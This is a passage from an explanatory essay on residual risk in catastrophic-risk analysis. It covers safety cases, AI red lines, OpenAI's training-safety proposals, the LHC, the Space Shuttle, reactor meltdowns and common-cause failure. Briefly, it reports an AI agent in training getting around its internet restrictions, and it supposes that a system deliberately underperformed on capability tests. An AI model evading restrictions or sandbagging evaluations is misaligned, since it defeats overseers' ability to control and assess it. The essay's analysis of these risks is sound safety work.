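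They apply this only to harm that could spread through the whole world. In their view, that excludes an accident at a nuclear power station, where the damage is local, but includes genetically modified crops, which could spread uncontrollably and affect ecosystems everywhere. Many biologists would dispute that classification, and the argument cannot settle the dispute because it applies only once someone has shown that ruin is possible.

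The arithmetic also supports a weaker conclusion than a ban. Long-run survival is impossible if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk of extinction were 10% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. This is a strong reason to keep reducing the risk, but the risk never has to reach zero.

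The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a ban on a new crop could lead to famine if a blight destroyed the old ones. Taleb and colleagues can reply that their version covers only ruin, and that conventional farming has gone on for a very long time without causing it. This reply works when the alternative is old and its dangers are local, but it fails for a proposal to deflect asteroids. Launching and refusing to launch both carry some chance of global disaster, so somebody has to compare the two probabilities.

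Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle against catastrophe, for cases where the worst outcomes are terrible and nobody can assign them probabilities. He would still weigh the downsides of the precautions, including any new dangers they create. The two positions differ most over who must produce evidence when evidence is scarce.

### Red lines for AI

Campaigners have proposed similar limits for AI, which they call red lines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. These treaties prohibit a danger instead of managing it, so an inspector who finds a stockpile of nerve gas does not need to estimate the chance that anyone will use it.

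AI developers have so far written most of their thresholds in words. A company may promise to act if its model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, but Jackson and colleagues think such phrases are too vague to enforce consistently. California's SB 53 defines the harm more specifically, as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it covers risks that could plausibly contribute to such an event, and deciding what is plausible still requires a judgment of probability. Jackson and colleagues describe one proposal to use a network of linked probabilities to decide when a model has crossed a threshold and the developer must pause deployment or submit to an audit.

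They also cite work that proposes guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else. Nuclear regulators do something close to this. It is harder with AI, because nobody has an equivalent of filling the reactor's containment building with nitrogen to prevent a hydrogen explosion.

A developer could instead limit something it can measure directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well people can monitor the model.

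Checking a model against a fixed limit requires no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but choosing the limit requires at least a rough one. OpenAI does not name a ceiling and wants the limits to evolve as confidence in safety techniques grows. Their strictness will therefore depend on who judges that confidence.

Limits also put developers who obey them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If one developer stops and its rivals continue, the pause may do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI says all developers should follow shared standards so that the more cautious ones do not fall behind.

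### Safety cases

Google requires safety cases for models at its critical levels, and other industries have long used them. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case aims to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the risk is not unacceptable, so the method does not itself determine what is acceptable.

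The argument starts from a main claim, such as that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Claims about each hazardous event support it, for instance that the system will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. Each of these depends on further claims about how the developer trained, released and monitored the system. Test results and other data support those further claims. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram.

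A reviewer can reject a safety case because one necessary claim lacks good support, without estimating the total risk. The residual-risk formula doesn't allow for this kind of objection, because it gives the same R whether an analyst has excellent evidence for e = 0.99 or none.

Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers deal with residual risk. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe, and document everything they have done about the remaining risk. A named risk owner then either accepts that risk or funds more mitigation. In their example, a model has learned about dangerous weapons because there is too much training data to remove everything on the subject. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about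 safety rules before it answers. The feedback training may also make the model more likely to flatter its users. The risk owner has to accept that too, but a single value of e for weapons risk would not include it.

In Britain, the usual test for when to stop reducing a risk is whether it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The risk owner may accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP helps with existential catastrophe, where even a negligible probability multiplied by an apparently infinite harm gives an infinite risk. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no cost could be grossly disproportionate. ALARP gives a usable answer only if the risk owner puts a finite value on the harm or relies on established good practice,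 and there is little established practice for frontier AI yet.

British safety regulators combine ALARP with an upper limit. They normally consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce. That limit suits a factory whose neighbors face separate accidents. Applied to a single event that would kill everyone on Earth, it would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century.

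Feakins and colleagues criticize most existing safety cases for frontier AI because they concentrate on showing that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason. Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

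Another limitation, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that safety cases do not aim to cover every risk or estimate likelihoods, so they cannot show which of two systems is more dangerous. The group recommends using quantitative models as evidence within a safety case. A residual-risk estimate would then support one of the claims, and a reviewer could challenge it like any other evidence.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

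OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training on September 28, 2026, shortly after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that the result may be less rigorous than safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

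Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The executives responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

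These rules can stop a run without anyone estimating the risk. One unconvinced manager can veto the run without producing a rival estimate, and once an alert goes off, the run pauses without anyone having to decide. The weakness of the veto is that the managers all work for the developer and may share its interest in finishing the run.

The guidelines partly answer the complaint that safety cases come too late, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the September proposal would necessarily be enough,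 but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

### Plans that work in several futures

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing between plans when experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the RAND report, helped develop it. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of these futures, even if it is not the best in any one.

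One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best plan for that future. Here is an invented example for pandemic preparation, with total costs and losses in billions of dollars:

| Plan | Flu pandemic | Engineered virus | No outbreak | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 500 | 900 | 0 | 600 |
| Stockpile of flu vaccine | 100 | 900 | 20 | 600 |
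| Flexible vaccine factories | 200 | 300 | 50 | 100 |

The factories are the best plan in only one of the three futures, but in the other two they are at most $100 billion worse than the best plan. If the chance of a flu pandemic is 10%, the factories have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of an engineered virus is above about 6%. Experts who disagree over whether that chance is 10% or 40% can therefore agree on the plan, though their estimates of the residual risk would be very different.

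RAND researchers used the method for a water agency in Southern California. They found that its existing plan became expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, less water seeped into the aquifers, and climate change cut supplies from elsewhere. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare further measures without settling how likely they were.

The result depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which a factory accidentally releases a virus and causes $2 trillion in damage. The factory plan then has the largest regret of the three, however unlikely the accident is. Practitioners reduce this problem by examining thousands of futures and counting how often a plan fails, instead of judging it by its worst case. But the count depends on how many futures of each type they generate, so the choice of sample has much the same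 effect as assigning probabilities.

### Standing capacity for what remains

The United Nations defines residual risk as the disaster risk that remains even when effective measures are in place, and for which people must maintain the capacity for emergency response and recovery. For example, a town behind a good levee still needs boats, shelters and a way to pay for rebuilding.

The UN definition makes a practical difference even if an accountant treats the boats and shelters as more mitigations, each with its own value of e, like the response and resilience layers in the model of extinction risk. The formula gives a figure that someone can accept and do nothing more about, particularly if the software rounds it to zero. Under the UN definition, accepting the risk means continuing to pay for the ability to respond to it.

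This matters most where prevention is impossible. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to make a supereruption less likely, so they look to warnings, evacuation and recovery. They list stockpiles of food and medical supplies and arrangements to keep governments functioning for nuclear war, and faster development of medical countermeasures for pandemics. None of these measures requires a precise probability, although deciding how much food to store requires some idea of the disaster's likely scale.

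The same table lists response to and recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. The UN definition makes no exception for uncertainty, so a government that accepted a residual risk from AI would still have to decide what response and recovery capacity to maintain. No such capacity could help after extinction, so only mitigations that work beforehand matter for that risk.

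## How often the calculation itself is wrong

The case for relying on a mitigation against extinction often rests on a calculated probability, and any calculation may contain a mistake. A small chance of a mistake hardly changes the risk when the calculated figure is large, but it can be far greater than the calculated risk when that figure is tiny.

### A reported one in a billion

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

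P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(X | A), because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed.

In their example, the argument looks solid, and the chance that it has a flaw is 1 in 1,000. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

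This is about one in a million, or a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

Even if the report's estimate were one in a trillion, or zero, the reader's estimate would still be about one in a million. To lower that estimate, someone would have to make a flaw less likely or show that a flaw would be harmless. For ordinary risks, the correction for possible flaws is too small to bother with. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

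### A mitigation that may not work at all

The same reasoning applies to effectiveness. Suppose an analyst puts a mitigation's effectiveness at e, but there is a probability d that it does not work at all. The fraction of the risk that remains, on average, is

(1 − d)(1 − e) + d

With e = 0.999 and d = 0.05, this is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. The stated figure was 0.1%, so the residual risk is 51 times as high as the analyst reported. The same 5% doubt makes much less difference to a weaker mitigation:

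| Stated effectiveness | Risk remaining, as stated | Risk remaining with a 5% doubt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 1.45 |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 5.01% | 501 |

Engineers who improved the mitigation from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the residual risk. If they left it at 99.9% but reduced the doubt from 5% to 1%, the residual risk would fall from 5.1% to 1.1%.

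Many mitigations are easy to test under realistic conditions. A useless sprinkler fails its first realistic test, so a single success removes most of the doubt about whether it works at all. A refuge from a global catastrophe is harder to test. Its builders can check the air filters and food stores, but they cannot try the refuge out in a global collapse, so the doubt about whether it works at all may stay near 5% however carefully they measure the parts.

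### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity. She builds a model from it by deciding which bodies to include and estimating their positions, speeds and masses. Then she calculates. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are both adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

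P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The middle factor is conditional because a bad theory usually leads to a bad model. The last factor doesn't depend on the other two, because people can do correct arithmetic on a wrong model.

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric.

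These are anecdotes, and the rate of such errors is harder to establish. One indication is the raw rate of journal retractions, which was about 6 in 100,000 in a large biomedical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues use evidence from hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable for them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors.

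None of these rates is exactly the one the formula needs. Most of the errors in the journals came from rounding or transcription, and few such slips would reverse a finding that something is safe. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth also gets more scrutiny than a typical biomedical paper. The evidence makes a one-in-a-billion chance of error very hard to believe, but it does not show whether the right figure for a careful report is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

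### The Large Hadron Collider

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, might destroy the planet. They feared that a collision could produce a black hole or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more strange matter.

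The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which strike the Moon and the stars with more energy than any collider can reach. The Moon and stars are still there, so such collisions seem harmless. An influential analysis for the RHIC used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. But the analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

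The argument turned out to have a gap. If collisions destroyed planets, only people whose planet had survived by luck could consider the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the RHIC had already been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

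*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the arguments about black holes also kept changing. In 1999, physicists announced that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. In a 2003 report, CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

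The resulting paper, published in 2008, used several arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

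Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case for the LHC was incomplete. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it.

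A defender of the LHC can reply that 0.15% is not low. A flaw in a safety argument is not a reason to expect disaster, since most of what physicists do would be safe even if nobody had written a safety argument for it. The RHIC analysis did have a gap, but the corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews a foregone conclusion because the cosmic-ray argument countered every new speculation. Johnson takes this remark as a sign that the reviewers lacked detachment. He notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and that outside experts are scarce because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN.

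The history therefore supports Ord and colleagues on one of their two inputs. At least two of the published safety arguments for colliders had serious gaps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw looks too low. The history offers little evidence about the other input, the chance of disaster given a flaw, on which the dispute over whether the LHC was acceptable mostly depends.

### Can doubt lower the estimate, and does it ever end?

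Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could make a risk look too high as easily as too low. But if an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument would raise the estimate. Likewise, doubt would lower an estimate that a mitigation is 99.9% effective, since its true effectiveness could be up to 99.9 percentage points lower but at most 0.1 points higher.

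Independent supporting arguments can reduce the doubt, which answers another objection, that the doubt never ends because every argument might be flawed. If two independent arguments both give a risk of one in a billion and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall estimate in the example then falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The arguments have to be independent, which is difficult when the same small community of specialists writes and reviews them.

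The objection also applies to *Probing the Improbable*. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that their own method is wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The estimate would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If nobody can be sure that a disaster is less likely than one in a million, almost any action might seem too risky when the possible disaster is large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to cause enormous harm if you refuse. You don't believe him, but however small the probability you assign to his story, he can name a harm so large that the expected loss from refusing exceeds the value of the wallet.

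Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out, but since there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel. The same argument applies to the mugger if his threat is no more plausible than its opposite, but not to an engineered pandemic or a collider, for which critics have described a mechanism.

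In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the rule in its title, that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that tiny probabilities of vast harm are a reasonable worry about this rule, and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts cite are very far from tiny.

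This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is less help in deciding when to stop. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Nobody could show by argument alone that a new technology meets that limit. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000. A developer could fairly ask whether any evidence would be enough, which is the complaint Price wanted to answer.

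His rule is more useful for deciding who has to prove what. Someone who dismisses a catastrophic risk must be very confident, much more so than someone who only wants it investigated. Price asks whether people who dismiss such risks have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which we can compare estimates of the chance of disaster with what happened. In 1986, *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

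People disagreed almost as widely about the main engines alone:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before the program ended in 2011 and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about 1 in 68 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been. Two losses are too few to fix the rate precisely, but they are compatible with anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, which rules out the managers' estimate.

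The managers relied partly on past success. All 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last flight had returned safely, but even if the risk were 1 in 68 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 70%. There had also been warning signs. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, a third of the way through their radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in a test had failed only when cut through a full radius. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Similarly, if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

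The managers had largely avoided calculating, so their figure was not a failure of calculation. In one document, NASA favored engineering judgment over "numerical probability usage" for crewed flight. The range safety officer instead counted failures, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps slightly under 1 in 100 with special care. The officer's count came much closer to the Shuttle's record than the senior managers' judgment did.

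NASA later built a detailed probabilistic model of the Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used it to estimate in hindsight the risk of earlier flights, using what engineers had learned in 30 years. The risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole program. It did not fall much over the first 25 flights, fell in steps after the two accidents, and sometimes rose when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. The average of 1 in 68 therefore combines more dangerous early flights with safer later ones.

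Hamlin says the steps occurred because engineers could not reduce the largest risks until the accidents revealed them. That is only partly true of the seals. Price recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied them, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier and argued for hours against the launch, but managers overruled them.

### Reactor meltdowns

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of accidents in great detail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which American regulators published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forward from one failure to its possible consequences. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

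Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at a calculated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect a single meltdown. Cores have melted in three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five melted cores.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima, which the same tsunami caused, are counted separately or as one accident. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of five or more meltdowns is about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence that the study was too optimistic if the meltdowns were unrelated. Counting Fukushima once leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. This suggests that the study was too optimistic, but a statistician would not normally reject the calculation because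 of it.

Defenders of the calculations object that the record mixes very different plants. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building, and the American study did not cover it. American reactors alone have had one major meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the calculated rate implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time. Operators also changed their equipment and training after each accident, so the past rate may overstate the present one. Three accidents are also a small sample, compatible with any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year.

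These are fair points, but regulators had licensed all of these plants, including the old designs, as safe enough to run. Leaving out each design after it fails will make any record look good. Someone could also count more accidents, such as the one in 1966 when fuel melted in the small Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit.

The small sample is a bigger problem for newer reactors, whose designers often calculate a meltdown rate of 1 in a million or lower. Suppose 500 such reactors ran for a century without a meltdown. That would not show that the rate was 1 in a million, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 61% chance of producing the same clean record. The actual record suggests that the 1975 figure was too low by perhaps a factor of three, but it cannot show whether the modern figures are too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. A flaw in the argument matters most when the calculated probability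 is this low.

### Scenarios missing from the list

A scenario the analysts did not think of adds nothing to their total, as if its probability were zero. Feynman shows how to do better when there is a history of surprises. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gives a 1 in 500 chance, per engine per mission, of a serious failure from a cause nobody had yet identified. Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all scenario needs a frequency of this kind, but Feynman could estimate one only because engines can fail on a test stand without killing anyone.

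Advanced AI has no such history of catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts tend to infer future risks only from past catastrophes, which leaves out the second and third groups. This matters less in medicine, because doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a new drug causes it.

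Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed stories of catastrophes while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues think detailed stories can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a story that sounds alarming in outline may look unlikely once someone fills in each step. They accept that, even with this process, nobody can tell how many scenarios the team has missed.

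### What quantitative AI risk models leave out

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more complete methods for quantifying AI risk, which SaferAI has tested mostly on cyberattacks. The method multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems of a given difficulty. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the total yearly damage.

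To check the review process, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and didn't check whether he would notice a missing scenario.

Murray and colleagues' categories of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. They chose a small set partly by looking at which attacks have been common, and they acknowledge that this biases the method towards historically common scenarios. An AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program might be left out. They think the bias may be justified for forecasts covering the next 12 months, when novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk. It would be harder to justify for a ten-year forecast.

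They also recommend modeling tail risks separately. Their experts estimate a range for the average damage from an attack, which does not capture how much damage varies between attacks. If the losses have a fat tail, the method probably underestimates the total. The method also produces no figure for total risk, because making each scenario detailed enough to estimate meant covering fewer scenarios.

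The models also simplify by assuming that the tests that supply their inputs reveal what an AI system can do. The tests may have missed some of its abilities, perhaps because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the chance of this, it would outweigh every other parameter. This is Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments, applied to AI.

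Finally, the method sets the probability of routes to harm that the analysts have not modeled to zero, for simplicity. This matters a great deal for residual risk. Suppose the analysts know of two routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance of succeeding in a year, and there is a third with a 5% chance that they have missed. A new safeguard blocks 99% of attempts by each of the known routes and does nothing about the third:

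| | Calculated risk, two routes | Actual risk, three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1.99% | 6.89% |
| After the safeguard | 0.02% | 5.02% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| Reduction as a share of the risk | 99% | 27% |

The analysts are nearly right about how much risk the safeguard removes, but the risk that remains is about 250 times what they calculated. Such a mistake would be hard to discover from experience. Forecasters can check a flood risk model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, and that the models are meant to help prevent them.

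For now, researchers can compare several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different totals for the damage but show the same safeguard helping most, that result is useful, at least where the safeguards have similar effects on the scenarios the models leave out. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk, which can be enough to compare safeguards but not to decide whether a system is safe to release. In the example, a regulator that allows a risk of at most 0.1% a year would approve a system whose actual risk was 5%.

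## Whether mitigations fail together

A risk model that includes every scenario can still be badly wrong if it assumes that mitigations fail independently. Layer-of-protection analysis excludes obvious dependencies, such as an alarm that uses the same sensor as the controller. But two pumps with no parts in common may be in the same basement or depend on the same technician, so they could still fail together.

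### What multiplication assumes

Suppose three layers protect a plant, and each fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is correct only if the layers are independent, which means that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. The formula that holds without this assumption is

P(all three fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

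where F₁ means that the first layer fails, and so on. The three-layer model of extinction risk has this form.

When one layer fails, the cause often threatens the other layers too. Suppose the first layer fails 1 time in 100, the second fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, and the third fails half the time when both have failed. The probability that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. Each layer could still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100, so its maintenance records would look the same as if the layers were independent. From those records alone, an engineer can only say that the probability of a triple failure is between zero and 1 in 100.

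In *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why the same thing happened to several components. Most coupling factors are things the components have in common, such as design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise because someone miscalibrated them, or because solids have blocked the pipe that feeds them. The failures need not happen at the same time. Damp air may ruin the gas detectors in a room one by one over a long period, and if nobody tests them before the last one fails, the room has no protection.

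Dependence occasionally helps. If two machines heat or shake each other, stopping one for repair reduces the strain on the other. But Rausand notes that harmful dependence is usually more relevant in risk analysis.

### The beta-factor model

The most widely used model of common-cause failure has a single extra parameter. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each of three layers fails with probability q, then approximately

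P(all three fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]³

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats all three layers at once, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, their sum is 0.0005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 10,000. That is about 500 times the chance for fully independent layers, even though 95% of each layer's failures are independent of the others.

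| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.01 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.00 in 10,000 |

The second layer is still well worth having, but the third removes only 15% of the remaining risk, and the fourth almost nothing. An engineer who wanted a safer plant would do better to look for shared causes of failure, because halving β would halve the risk.

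Common-cause failures are rare, so there is seldom enough data to estimate β directly. Analysts often use a checklist instead. The one in the international standard IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. It gives a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the equipment that carries out the safety action, such as valves. In the three-layer example, that range puts the chance of a triple failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even the lowest value is about 100 times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

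The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. It cannot represent damp that ruins two detectors out of three, and may overstate the risk in such cases. Analysts also usually hold the total failure rate fixed, so when engineers remove a shared cause and β falls, the calculated rate of separate failures rises even though the components are no worse. Both problems matter much less than the error from leaving β out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

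### Fukushima

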